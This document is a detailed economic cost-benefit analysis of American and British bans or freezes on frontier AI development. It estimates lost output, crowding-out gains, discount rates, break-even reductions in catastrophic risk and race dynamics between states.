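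The standard of evidence matters even more than the deadline. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes a tiered system in which developers of the least capable systems would only have to notify the regulator, while developers of the most capable would need quantitative guarantees of safety and controllability before they began development. Nobody can currently give such guarantees for a large neural network, so no company would receive a top-tier licence until someone can. If that tier began just above today's best models, the law would in effect halt frontier development. ControlAI's requirement for a robust safety case could have the same effect if the regulator interpreted "robust" strictly.

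Investors would not know in advance which kind of regulator they would get. If they saw a 20% chance that the regulator would never approve a more capable model and an 80% chance of quick three-month reviews, the expected loss in year ten would be $99–231 billion, about nine times the loss from quick reviews alone. The government could reduce that uncertainty by publishing the required tests before the law takes effect and by deciding the first few applications quickly.

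## Subtracting the economic gains from a halt

A halt would free some of the workers, electricity and savings that frontier AI now uses, so an estimate of the halt's cost should subtract what these resources would produce elsewhere. For a permanent freeze, assuming they are reused quickly lowers the earlier estimate of lost investment output from $2 trillion to about $87 billion.

### How crowding out works

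Suppose a town has 100 electricians, all employed, and a data centre hires ten of them by paying more. Ten fewer electricians now wire houses, which economists call crowding out. If the data centre closes, the ten can go back to wiring houses and the town loses little. But if the ten had been unemployed before the data centre hired them, closing it would put them out of work again. Krugman (2026) makes the same distinction for the whole economy in *AI Versus Everything Else*: crowding out happens near full employment, while in a slump extra spending tends to encourage other investment.

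The United States was close to full employment in autumn 2026. New claims for unemployment benefit averaged 197,000 a week, the lowest since 1969, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *A 3.4% GDP print hides a ‘haunted’ housing market*. Investment outside AI was weak. Baker points out that spending on structures other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025, and real spending on other equipment has barely risen in two years. In the last quarter of 2025, investment in computer and communications equipment rose 61% while investment in other equipment fell 17%, according to Edwards (2026), in *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative*.

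Some of that weakness has other causes, which a halt would not remove. Construction materials and fuel cost 8.1% more in May 2026 than a year earlier, mainly because of expensive diesel and tariffs on metals, according to KPMG's *Construction spending lags overall* (2026).

### Interest rates and housing

Housing investment fell at an annual rate of 3.3% in the third quarter of 2026, while investment in computers rose at 37.4%. Interest rates could explain part of the difference, because interest makes up more of the yearly cost of owning assets that last longer. Suppose a chip loses 25% of its value each year and a house loses 2%. If the interest rate rises from 6% to 7%, the yearly cost of owning the chip rises from 31% to 32% of its price, an increase of about 3%. The yearly cost of owning the house rises from 8% to 9% of its price, an increase of 12.5%. Higher rates therefore deter homebuyers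 more than AI companies.

The rate on a standard 30-year mortgage rose from about 6% before the Iran war to almost 7.3% by early October, adding $431 to the monthly payment on a $500,000 loan. *Who Dropped the Bonds?* (Krugman, 2026) attributes most of the rise in long-term rates to AI companies' demand for funds, with the war as a trigger. Baker reports that this demand is the usual explanation for why the yield on ten-year government bonds rose roughly one percentage point over the past year, but doubts it. Investors may instead expect the Federal Reserve to keep short-term rates higher. Most of the increase in mortgage rates also came within two months, which is hard to explain by a years-long investment boom.

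Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, tested whether AI news had moved the natural interest rate, the real short-term rate that investors expect once temporary shocks have passed. They added up the changes in four estimates of this rate over the three days around each important model release in the first half of the decade. The estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points on those days, although many estimates of the natural rate have risen by about one point since 2020. This is decent evidence against the idea that better models push rates up by promising faster growth. It is weaker evidence about crowding out, because the data end before the 2026 surge and investors learn little from a model release about how much AI companies will borrow.

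To the extent that foreigners are financing the AI boom, a halt would reduce American borrowing abroad instead of freeing savings for American homes. Krugman argues that the technology boom of the 1990s did not crowd out other investment because foreign money paid for much of it, and he sees no such inflow this time. But Baker's figures show a real trade deficit of $1,320 billion a year in the third quarter, close to the record, mostly because of chips. A country that runs a trade deficit has to borrow from foreigners or sell them assets, so foreigners are financing at least some of the boom.

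For a rough range, suppose AI investment grew by $200 billion over the year in which yields rose by one point. If that growth caused the whole rise, a frontier freeze that stopped $150 billion of investment would lower rates by 0.75 points and save about $250 a month for the borrower above. If it caused only a quarter of the rise, rates would fall by 0.19 points and the borrower would save about $65 a month. Most of the saving is a transfer from lenders, and the country gains only when lower rates lead to more building or other useful investment.

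Bond yields could fall within days of a ban, but housing would take much longer to respond. Federal Reserve policy could speed up that response. The Fed's vice chair, Philip Jefferson, has warned that AI investment is adding to demand and inflation, according to EconoTimes' *Jefferson Says AI Investment Is Adding to U.S. Inflation Pressure* (2026). Goldman Sachs expected another rate rise in December, and a halt might make such rises unnecessary. James Hamilton wrote on Econbrowser that he expects any tightening to hit housing hardest, so housing would also gain most from avoiding it.

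A British halt would hardly affect interest rates, since Britain has little AI investment to stop and borrows in world markets. An American halt might lower British mortgage rates more than a British one would.

### Construction workers

Contractors who work on American houses cut 27,800 jobs in the year to November 2026, while those who work on data centres, factories and offices added 80,600, according to *Millennials waiting on starter homes got more bad news Friday* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Pay at non-residential electrical contractors rose by 6.7% in the year to the first quarter, compared with 2.6% at residential ones, the widest gap since at least 2000. Across nine trades, an average of 47% of homebuilders reported shortages in September.

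Oxford Economics estimated how many workers housing may have lost to data centres by comparing the ten states where data-centre spending is highest with the rest of the country (Once, 2026, *Data center construction is draining homebuilders' skilled workforce*). Since late 2021, non-residential construction employment has outgrown residential employment by 13.2% in the typical top-ten state and by 3.5% elsewhere. If the ten had followed the others, up to 45,000 more people would be building homes. This is an upper limit because the ten states may differ from the rest in other ways, and Oxford Economics describes only "early signs of crowding out".

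On the earlier assumptions, a freeze would end about 100,000 construction jobs, so homebuilders could not absorb everyone even if they hired all 45,000. They would not hire that many now, with their confidence at its lowest since 2012. Oxford Economics thinks data centres are currently cushioning the weak housing market. Ken Simonson, chief economist of a contractors' association, blames the housing slump mostly on mortgage rates and on house prices that are high relative to incomes. If he is right, many of the laid-off workers would have to look for work on factories, offices and power lines until rates fell. Oxford Economics also expects homebuilding to recover slowly after a data-centre bust, because workers and trainees would take time to return.

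The value of the extra homes looks modest. The National Association of Home Builders, a trade group, put the cost of the skilled-labour shortage at $10.8 billion a year in *HBI Report Reveals Economic Impact of Labor Shortages on Housing Production* (NAHB, 2025). Of this, $8.1 billion is for 19,000 unbuilt homes and the rest is for the higher carrying costs of slower building. If a freeze relieved a quarter of the shortage, the gain would be less than $2.7 billion a year, because the value of a home includes land and materials that could otherwise be put to other uses.

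Other builders might also pay less. International Business Times' *US Data Center Construction Costs Surge 13%* (2026) reports that the consultancy Turner & Townsend expects construction costs worldwide to rise by only 4.5% in 2026. Turner & Townsend also finds that contractors are favouring technology projects because the margins are often higher. With fewer of those projects, contractors would bid on more hospitals and offices.

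### Chips and computers

Computer prices had been falling for decades, but in the third quarter they rose at an annual rate of 13.1%, as Baker notes. AI companies' demand for memory chips has also raised costs for makers of cars and personal computers, according to Krugman.

The United States as a whole would gain from cheaper chips to the extent that foreign companies make them. If American buyers outside AI spend $300 billion a year on computers and chips, and a freeze lowers prices by 3%, they save $9 billion a year. If foreign producers bear four fifths of the price cut, the country gains about $7 billion. Britain would gain in the same way from an American freeze, but a British freeze would be too small to affect world prices.

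This gain could arrive within months but might not last. Under the earlier assumptions, a freeze would free up AI chips equal to only about two months of new supply. Foreign laboratories could buy many of them, and chipmakers will eventually expand production with or without a ban.

### Electricity bills

American electricity prices rose by 6.1% in a year, compared with 3.8% for all consumer prices, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *The $1 Trillion AI Data Center Buildout* (2026). Campaigners blame data centres for higher energy bills, as Bharwani, Jones and colleagues (2026) do in *The Hidden Costs of AI for American Households*. Fuel, storms and old power lines also raise prices, so the whole increase cannot be counted as savings from a ban.

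Better evidence comes from PJM, a grid that serves about 67 million people in the eastern United States. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available, and the most expensive plant it needs sets the price for all. Its independent market monitor calculated that existing and expected data centres added $9.3 billion to the cost of the auction covering the year from June 2025, or 63% of the total. That is about $140 for each person served, although businesses pay part of it.

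Nationally, however, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that states where electricity use grew faster between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price increases, because more customers shared the fixed costs of the network. Data centres probably lower bills where there is spare capacity and raise them where new power plants are slow to come online. Shortages may become more common. A study led by Carnegie Mellon University projected that data centres and cryptocurrency mining could raise the average cost of generating American electricity by 8% by 2030, and by more than 25% in parts of Virginia.

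If a freeze stopped a quarter of the growth behind PJM's $9.3 billion, customers there might save $2.3 billion a year, or about $35 a person. Most of that would be a transfer from power companies, and the country as a whole would save only the fuel and new plants it no longer needed. Customers' savings would be delayed because auctions fix prices in advance, and would be small if data centres used the same power for inference. Bills could rise if a utility had already built power lines for a data centre that never opened.

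### What engineers and researchers would do instead

A researcher who leaves frontier training might design medicines, improve a licensed tool or work on AI safety. The value of this new work should be subtracted from the loss of the frontier work that stopped. The researcher's new salary is a rough measure of that value. In the earlier example, an American's pay falls from $800,000 to $500,000. If 90% of the 12,000 people affected by a freeze stay in the country, they produce about $5.4 billion a year in their new jobs, at $500,000 each. The earlier estimate for those who stay was based only on their pay cut, so it already includes this gain.

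Specialists from a shrinking industry usually keep most of their earning power. The economists Johan Hombert and Adrien Matray followed skilled French workers who started in information technology during the boom of the late 1990s. Fifteen years later, these workers earned several per cent less than similar people who had started in other industries, apparently because their skills had become outdated. That loss is much smaller than the 37.5% pay cut in the example, though frontier researchers could lose more because laboratories now pay them so much.

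AI researchers and engineers who change jobs after a halt may at first produce less than their salaries suggest. In a study of millions of papers and patents, Ryan Hill and colleagues found that the further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact the new work had. An engineer who moves from training language models to training models of proteins would lose less than one who takes up laboratory biology. Most would therefore probably move to permitted AI work. That would be easier under a narrow ban than under a compute cap, which would leave fewer related jobs.

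### Avoided layoffs

Evidence on how many jobs AI has eliminated is mixed. American employers cited AI for about 55,000 of the roughly 1.2 million job cuts they announced in 2025, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Employers may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or replace people with AI without saying so. Stanford economists found in 2025 that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. A Danish study the same year found that chatbots had essentially no effect on workers' pay or hours.

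Even a correct count would not measure the gain from a ban, because a worker replaced by AI can produce something else. Suppose a worker produces $60,000 a year, AI can do the same work for $20,000, and the worker could earn $50,000 in another job. If the worker finds that job after six months, replacement raises national output by $5,000 in the first year and $30,000 in each later year. A ban that saves the original job gives up those gains. If the worker stays unemployed for more than about seven months, though, replacement reduces output in the first year.

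Slower replacement helps most when it prevents many people from looking for work at once. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter found that American men who lost long-held jobs in mass layoffs eventually lost earnings worth 1.4 years of their previous pay if unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. Spreading layoffs over several years could therefore reduce the earnings lost from each layoff.

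The gain from avoided job losses would start small and grow only as newer models would have taken over more jobs. The main estimate already includes the lost productivity, so the estimator should count as a gain only the unemployment and lasting pay losses that the halt avoids. This gain would shrink if foreign models replaced the same workers or if the halt caused a recession.

### From released investment to recovered output

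The table applies the same assumptions to all three bans. It uses the case in which AI caused a quarter of the rise in interest rates.

| | Narrow ban | Frontier freeze | Compute cap | When it would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in interest rates (percentage points) | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.30 | Days for yields; a year or more for homes |
| Construction workers released | 20,000 | 100,000 | 160,000 | Months to years |
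| World's AI computing released | 2% | 14% | 18% | Months |
| Saving for PJM customers per year | $0.5 billion | $2.3 billion | $3.7 billion | After the next auctions |
| Specialists who stay and change jobs | 1,600 | 10,800 | 13,600 | Months; longer in a new field |
| Labour-saving effect of new models prevented | 10% | 100% | 56–100% | Slowly, over years |

These gains cannot simply be added together, because some are steps towards the same result. Lower interest rates and released electricians, for example, both lead to the same extra houses. It is safer to start with the lost output and estimate how much of it returns:

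recovered output = output lost × share back in use × value in the new use ÷ value in the old use

The $150 billion of investment that a freeze stops each year corresponds to $60 billion of lost output, split here between pay and capital as in the tax estimate. Suppose 60% of the engineers' time, 40% of the builders' time and 20% of the capital are back in use in the first year. These shares rise to 90%, 60% and 50% in the second year, and everything is in use from the third. Once back at work, engineers produce 62.5% of what they did before, in line with the pay cut above, and the other resources produce 90%.

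| | Output lost per year | Recovered in year one | Year two | Year three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers and researchers | $25 billion | $9.4 billion | $14.1 billion | $15.6 billion |
| Builders and other workers | $15 billion | $5.4 billion | $8.1 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Capital | $20 billion | $3.6 billion | $9.0 billion | $18.0 billion |
| Total | $60 billion | $18.4 billion | $31.2 billion | $47.1 billion |

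By the third year, the freeze costs about $13 billion a year instead of $60 billion. The present value of the loss is about $470 billion if that annual loss lasts forever, and about $150 billion if it ends after ten years as new graduates train for other work. The 90% figure for capital could be too low. Krugman argues that the tax code subsidises data centres, and if so, some of the money may produce more elsewhere.

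With the same mix, the economy would recover about $9 billion of the $12 billion lost to a narrow ban in the third year, and $75 billion of the $96 billion lost to a compute cap. Recovery under the cap would probably be slower, since more people would be looking for work at the same time. Under a two-year freeze, the economy would recover only about $50 billion of the $120 billion loss before laboratories began hiring again. Britain would mainly release researchers. At the engineers' recovery rate of 62.5%, it would still lose £0.3–0.6 billion of the initial £0.75–1.5 billion a year.

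If weak demand in a recession halved the proportions of freed resources back in use, the economy would recover only $24 billion in the third year of a freeze. A sudden freeze could itself weaken demand, because the fall in share prices might reduce output by about another $100 billion a year. Lower interest rates would have to offset much of that loss before other employers wanted the freed workers. Subtracting a large recovery is therefore most justified if a ban comes with enough notice to avoid a panic and the economy is as short of workers as the United States was in autumn 2026.

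## Valuing uncertain future gains in cost-benefit analysis

If future AI could replace workers and researchers, a permanent ban might leave American output 40% lower after 20 years than it would be without the ban. That would be far larger than any other loss from a halt, but the growth may never come. Officials assessing a ban have to decide how much weight to give this possible loss and how much to give the catastrophe the ban is supposed to prevent, which is also uncertain.

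### What official guidance requires

American agencies assess new rules under Circular A-4, guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Congress could pass a ban without such an assessment, but an agency writing licensing rules under that law would normally need one. The 2003 version of the circular is in force. OMB replaced it in 2023, but a White House executive order (2025) told OMB to reinstate it. Some experts object that federal law requires peer review of such guidance, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*.

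Under the 2003 version of Circular A-4, agencies discount future effects at both 3% and 7% a year. The 2023 version's default rate was 2%. A gain of $1 trillion in 20 years is worth $673 billion today at 2%, $554 billion at 3% and $258 billion at 7%. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* notes that the 2023 version also recommended counting effects on the whole world. The 2003 version concentrates on effects on Americans.

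The 2003 circular requires a formal uncertainty analysis, with probabilities for the possible outcomes, for rules with effects above $1 billion a year. If an agency cannot put a value on an effect, it should work out how large the effect would have to be to change the conclusion. It may also count the benefit of delaying a decision, if the delay will bring information and some of the costs are irreversible.

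British departments follow HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)*, which covers regulation as well as spending. They compare each option with "business as usual" and count effects on UK residents. They must report benefits they cannot value in money alongside those they can. They also calculate switching values, the points at which a changed assumption would make an option poor value. To correct for optimism, they raise estimated costs and lower estimated benefits. This correction is awkward for a ban because it would raise the estimate of AI's lost gains, which are a cost of the ban, when forecasts of those gains may already be too optimistic.

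HM Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026) gives the reasoning behind the British discount rate:

discount rate = impatience + catastrophic risk + μ × growth in consumption per person

The guidance sets impatience at 0.5%, catastrophic risk at 1% and growth at 2%. μ measures how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer. With μ at 1, the discount rate is 3.5%. The government has since lowered it to 3%, according to the University of York (2026). The guidance uses 1.5% for effects on life and health.

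AI could change two of these inputs. If it raised consumption growth to 4.6% a year, the same formula would give a rate of 6.1%, because people who will be much richer need extra money less. A successful ban would reduce the catastrophic risk. The independent review behind the cut, Freeman and Groom's *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), advises against relying too heavily on set rates for the largest, transformational projects and recommends analysing welfare directly instead. That seems right for a policy that could change the whole economy's growth rate.

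### A two-year delay and a permanent loss

The simplest way to include an uncertain loss is its expected value:

expected loss = probability of fast growth × loss if fast growth would have come

Suppose a $30 trillion economy would grow by 4.6% a year with fast AI growth and by 2% under a ban. After a two-year ban, growth returns to 4.6%, but output stays 4.9% below where it would have been without the ban. Under a permanent ban, output is 2.5% lower in the first year and 40% lower in the twentieth. The table shows the total losses over 20 years.

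| | Loss if fast growth would have come | Expected loss at 10% probability | Expected loss at 40% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban, 3% discount rate | $166 trillion | $17 trillion | $66 trillion |
| Permanent ban, 7% | $100 trillion | $10 trillion | $40 trillion |
| Two-year ban, no catching up, 3% | $34 trillion | $3.4 trillion | $14 trillion |
| Two-year ban, no catching up, 7% | $23 trillion | $2.3 trillion | $9 trillion |
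| Two-year ban, full recovery two years later, 3% | $3.1 trillion | $0.3 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
| Two-year ban, full recovery two years later, 7% | $2.8 trillion | $0.3 trillion | $1.1 trillion |

A two-year ban costs about a fifth as much as a permanent one even if the country never catches up, and about a fiftieth as much if it does. The discount rate matters less than either the length of the ban or the chance of catching up. All these figures are probably too high for a freeze, because they assume that the ban blocks all the extra growth.

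An expected loss of $17 trillion can mislead, because the country would not lose that amount in either scenario. It would lose either $166 trillion or only the ordinary costs of a ban. Officials should therefore also report the two scenarios separately, especially if nobody can defend the 10% probability given to the larger loss.

### Break-even risk and the value of waiting

Break-even analysis avoids having to estimate the benefit of a ban. It shows how much the ban would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe to be worth its cost:

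break-even fall in risk = cost of the ban ÷ (population × value of a life)

American agencies value a life at about $10 million (Jones 2025, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*), or $3,400 trillion for 340 million Americans. Without fast growth, a permanent freeze would cost $2.0–4.7 trillion in lost productivity over ten years, by the earlier estimate. It would break even if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by 0.06 to 0.14 percentage points. A two-year freeze, at $0.7–1.7 trillion, would need to lower it by 0.02 to 0.05 points. If there is a 40% chance that a permanent freeze would forgo $166 trillion of fast growth, it would need to lower the risk by about 2 points.

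A temporary halt can also be worth its cost because of what the country learns during it:

value of waiting = chance that new information changes the decision × loss avoided by changing it − cost of the delay

Suppose a two-year halt has an expected cost of $3.4 trillion, and there is a 20% chance that research during the halt would persuade the country not to resume. The halt is worth its cost if staying halted would then avoid a loss of at least $17 trillion, which is equivalent to a 0.5% chance of everyone dying. Waiting is worth more if resuming is easy, and less if rivals could gain a permanent lead in the meantime, since the halt would then be irreversible too. A country that halts alone would also learn from what happens in foreign laboratories, though it would still be exposed to their mistakes.

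### What investors expect

Financial markets offer a rough check on the probability of fast growth. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so interest rates should rise:

real interest rate = impatience + θ × expected growth

θ is the same quantity as the Treasury's μ. If θ is 2, certainty that growth would rise from 2% to 10% would raise real rates by 16 percentage points. A 10% chance of ten years of such growth would raise the ten-year rate by only about 0.8 points, and a 50% chance by about 5. Expecting extinction should also raise rates, because people have less reason to save for a future they do not expect to see. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that low long-term rates were therefore evidence against either rapid growth or extinction arriving soon.

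Many estimates of the natural interest rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. This rise is consistent with a small probability of explosive growth, but government borrowing and other causes could explain it equally well. Bond markets provide little evidence for a probability near 50%.

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses companies' investment as evidence. Companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI because they expect to profit, but their spending alone doesn't show how likely they think a payoff is or how large it would be. A 10% chance of $10 trillion and a 50% chance of $2 trillion justify the same investment. Companies also invest for their own profits, which could come from winning competitors' customers or lowering wage costs rather than from economic growth.

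### How much risk faster growth is worth

Multiplying a probability by trillions of dollars treats each dollar as equally valuable, however rich people become. Jones drops that assumption. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones considered AI that raises growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. A person who cares only about their own life should accept the gamble if:

(1 − risk) × value of life with AI ≥ value of life without AI

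The answer depends heavily on θ. If θ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much after income doubles. If θ is 2, it is worth a quarter as much, and if θ is 3, an eighth. The table shows results for a simplified version of the gamble. Growth without AI is 2%, a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, and people discount the future by 2% a year, half of which reflects their chance of dying from causes other than AI. In the last column, AI also halves that chance.

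| θ | Highest acceptable risk | If AI also halves mortality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 59% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% |

With θ at 2, even infinite consumption would raise the value of a year of life only from six to seven times today's consumption. A chance of death above one in seven would therefore not be worth taking to get it. Added years of life do not lose value in the way added consumption does, so Jones finds that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality.

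The British Treasury uses a figure of 1, at the bottom of this range, where growth justifies enormous risks. Its guidance also cites estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. A department that used the official figure without testing higher ones would leave one of the assessment's most important assumptions unexamined.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones's 2025 paper takes it for granted that someone will develop AI, and estimates how much to spend on making it safer. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger comes once in the next 10 to 20 years, that would justify spending 5–10% of income a year, provided the spending worked. The full rule is:

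spending ÷ remaining consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and the value of life is measured in years of consumption. With cautious values of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk and 180 years for the value of life, the answer is 1.8%.

In the main version of the model, the risk is 1% over ten years, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If the starting risk is 0.5%, the best share is 8.3%. Valuing one future generation as large as today's population raises the best share to 29.5%. Across 10 million simulations with different inputs, the best share averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of them because the risk was small or spending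 did little to reduce it.

If a permanent freeze cost the United States $450 billion to $1,050 billion in year ten, the loss would equal 1.5–3.5% of today's GDP, well below most of these figures. But in Jones's model, spending can remove half of the total risk, and one country's ban might remove much less. If spending can remove only a tenth of the risk, with everything else unchanged, the optimal amount of spending in the model falls to zero.

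### When stopping alone still pays

A country that stops alone bears nearly all of the cost, but the danger falls only as far as its own laboratories caused it:

fall in risk = total risk × country's share × (1 − part that moves abroad)

Suppose the total risk is 1%, American laboratories cause 60% of it, and half of their share would move to other countries after an American halt. The halt would then lower the risk by 0.3 percentage points, which is worth about $10 trillion to Americans. That is more than the ordinary productivity cost of a permanent freeze over ten years, but less than the expected loss from a 10% chance of losing $166 trillion. If Britain causes 3% of the risk and half of that would move to California, a British halt would lower the risk by 0.015 percentage points. At £2 million a life, that is worth about £21 billion, slightly more than the £10–20 billion present value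 of losing £0.3–0.6 billion a year for ever. Foreigners would get most of the benefit in both cases, and neither government's guidance gives them equal weight.

These sums leave out what the country loses if a rival builds superintelligence first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes this loss in a model of two states that each choose to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure loosely based on surveys of AI researchers, and in a catastrophe both states lose C. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay on the same model from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, stresses that this shared loss separates superintelligence from ordinary weapons, which mainly threaten the enemy.

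A pausing state develops AI slowly and safely, so it can still win. Stopping alone pays if:

C ≥ W × 0.85/0.15 × (e^B − 1) × chance of losing − 1

The chance of losing assumes that both states make the same choice. B measures how much racing helps, and equals 0.15 divided by the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence (σ). If two equal states are fairly certain what it takes (σ = 0.1) and the winner takes everything, a state that pauses alone cuts its chance of winning from 50% to 18%. The risk of catastrophe falls only from 15% to 12.3%, because the rival, which is still racing, will probably win. Pausing is then worthwhile only if a catastrophe is at least 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good, compared with 1.6 times if the rival also pauses.

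The table lists the lowest C at which stopping alone is worthwhile. The lead is 0.1 on the model's scale, which gives a 73% chance of winning at the lower uncertainty and 62% at the higher one.

| | State in the lead | Equal states | State behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, σ = 0.1 | 4.3 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the value, σ = 0.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 | 9.1 |
| Winner takes all, σ = 0.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.9 |

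If a safe win is worth the $166 trillion of fast growth and a catastrophe kills every American, C is about 20, and stopping alone is worthwhile in every case in the table. If losing control would do a tenth as much damage, stopping alone is worthwhile only for a leading state that is unsure what superintelligence requires. By this reasoning, the United States has a better case for stopping first than China does.

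The result depends on a country that pauses still having a chance to win the race. Under a full ban it would have none, so in the model the rival would win for certain, the risk of catastrophe would stay at 15%, and stopping alone would never be worthwhile, however bad the catastrophe. A real ban could turn out better, because an American freeze would probably slow Chinese laboratories that learn from American models, other countries might follow, and superintelligence might prove impossible to build soon. Roussel and colleagues also treat the race as a single decision, whereas a country could halt for two years and then reconsider.

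### Counting speculative gains and speculative risks

Leaving fast growth out of the assessment amounts to giving it a probability of zero, which is a stronger claim than most sceptics make. Some economists would still leave it out, because it has never happened in an advanced economy and the models that predict it rely on inputs that are close to guesses. A large enough guess can also decide the result. For example, a 2% chance of losing $166 trillion adds $3.3 trillion to the cost of a permanent ban, about as much as the ordinary productivity loss.

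The same objection applies to the risk. Surveyed AI researchers gave median estimates of 5% or 10% for an existential catastrophe, depending on the question, but nobody can check these figures against past cases. A government that took every speculative risk at face value could justify banning almost anything. The $10 million value of a life also comes mostly from how people respond to small everyday risks, such as those of dangerous jobs, and may not hold for a danger to everyone at once.

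Counting only the gain from advanced AI, or only the danger, is hard to defend. Sytsma's simulations of autonomous AI assume that the agents are safe, and Jones's spending model leaves out what a country would lose by not building AI. But the AI that could produce explosive growth is largely the same AI that could escape control. If both the gain and the danger depend on such systems being possible, the probability that they are possible cancels out of the comparison. To break even, a permanent ban that forgoes $166 trillion of growth must then lower the danger posed by such systems, if they do arrive, by about 4.9 percentage points at a 3% discount rate, or about 2.9 at 7%. Apart from the ordinary costs of the ban, this break-even figure should be almost the same however likely one thinks fast growth is.

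The probabilities would not cancel if much of the growth came from AI short of superintelligence, as the AI Futures Project expects. A narrow ban could then remove much of the danger while giving up little of the growth, whereas a permanent freeze would remove the danger but also give up the growth.

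## Adding up the cost for the United States and the United Kingdom

If each loss is counted only once, a permanent American frontier freeze would cost about $150 billion in its first year, or 0.5% of GDP, and about $425 billion in its tenth. A British freeze would cost about £0.8 billion in the first year and £2 billion in the tenth, provided British businesses could still buy new American models. These totals are illustrative because they rest mostly on assumptions. Other defensible assumptions would put the American figure for year ten from $11 billion to more than $2 trillion.

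### Which losses may be added together

The easiest mistake is to count the same loss twice by adding the fall in share prices to lost profits. Suppose a ban permanently cuts a company's annual profit from $10 a share to $5. At a discount rate of 8%, the share price drops from $125 to $62.50. That drop is the present value of the $5 a year in lost profit.

Investment causes a similar problem. GDP counts a data centre when a company builds it and counts its services when customers buy them. An estimate for a single year can therefore include both, but a total over many years should not, because the workers and materials that would have built the data centre can produce something else.

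| Item | Add to lost output? |
|---|---|
| Cancelled AI investment | Only the domestic part, minus what freed workers and capital produce |
| Lost sales of chipmakers and cloud companies | No; mostly the same investment seen from the seller's side |
| Fall in share prices | No; it reflects future profits |
| Lower household spending after that fall | Yes, for the first few years, after allowing for imports and lower interest rates |
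| Lost productivity among AI users | Yes, after allowing for models they can buy from abroad |
| Lost tax revenue | No; report it separately |
| Researchers who emigrate | Only what they would have added in other jobs at home |
| Licensing delays | No, if the productivity loss already includes them |
| Fast growth from autonomous AI | No; report it on its own line |

For an American freeze, adding $150 billion of cancelled investment, $39 billion of Nvidia's sales, $32 billion of cloud rent and $6.9 trillion of share value would give $7.1 trillion, nearly 50 times the first-year loss of output.

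### Assumptions for the United States

The estimate covers a permanent ban that the United States adopts alone, with imports of foreign models still legal. The two totals are:

first-year loss = investment output not yet replaced + output lost through lower household spending + output lost because users have older models

year-ten loss = investment output never replaced + (GDP × AI's yearly productivity gain × share that needs new models × years behind)

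"Years behind" compares the best model Americans can use with the one they would have had without the ban. Where a cell has three figures, they are for the narrow ban, the frontier freeze and the compute cap.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of $600 billion of AI investment lost | 0%, 10%, 20% | 5%, 25%, 40% | 15%, 50%, 70% |
| Domestic content of that investment | 25% | 40% | 60% |
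| Lost investment output replaced in year one | 31% | 31% | 15% |
| Lost investment output never replaced | 0% | 21% | 21% |
| Fall in household share wealth | $1.2, $6.9, $9.9 trillion | Same | Same |
| Spending lost per dollar of share wealth | 1 cent | 2 cents | 3 cents |
| Part of lost spending that reduces output in year one | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| AI's yearly productivity gain | 0.25 points | 0.5 points | 1 point |
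| Share of the gain that needs new models | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Average time behind during year one | None | 6 months | 6 months |
| Years behind in year ten, narrow ban | 0.25 | 1 | 5 |
| Years behind in year ten, freeze or cap | 0.5 | 5.5 | 10 |

In the low case, businesses take more than a year to put new models to use, so not having them does no harm in the first year. Under a freeze or a cap, how many years the country falls behind depends on foreign laboratories, which keep up the old American pace in the low case and half that pace in the middle case. In the high case, Americans cannot use better foreign models at all. Under the narrow ban, the low case assumes a three-month review, the middle case a twelve-month review, and the high case a twelve-month review that also delays training of the next model.

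This calculation uses a US GDP of $30 trillion, as the earlier estimates did. The true figure is somewhat higher, since BEA found that GDP in current dollars was growing at an annual rate of 6.2% in the third quarter of 2026. A larger GDP would raise the productivity losses in dollars but not as a share of the economy.

The federal government loses tax equal to 21% of lost output. In the first year, it also loses $4 billion, $22 billion or $30 billion of tax on capital gains and stock pay, depending on the ban, because share prices fall. The estimate leaves out the temporary rise in corporate tax when companies cancel equipment purchases and lose the deductions.

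### American totals

Each cell gives the middle case, with the low and high cases in brackets.

| Yearly loss, $ billion | Narrow ban | Frontier freeze | Compute cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, first year | 58 (6–190) | 148 (45–465) | 202 (70–615) |
| Federal tax, first year | 16 (5–43) | 53 (31–120) | 72 (45–160) |
| Output, year ten | 78 (6–1,060) | 425 (11–2,140) | 433 (11–2,150) |
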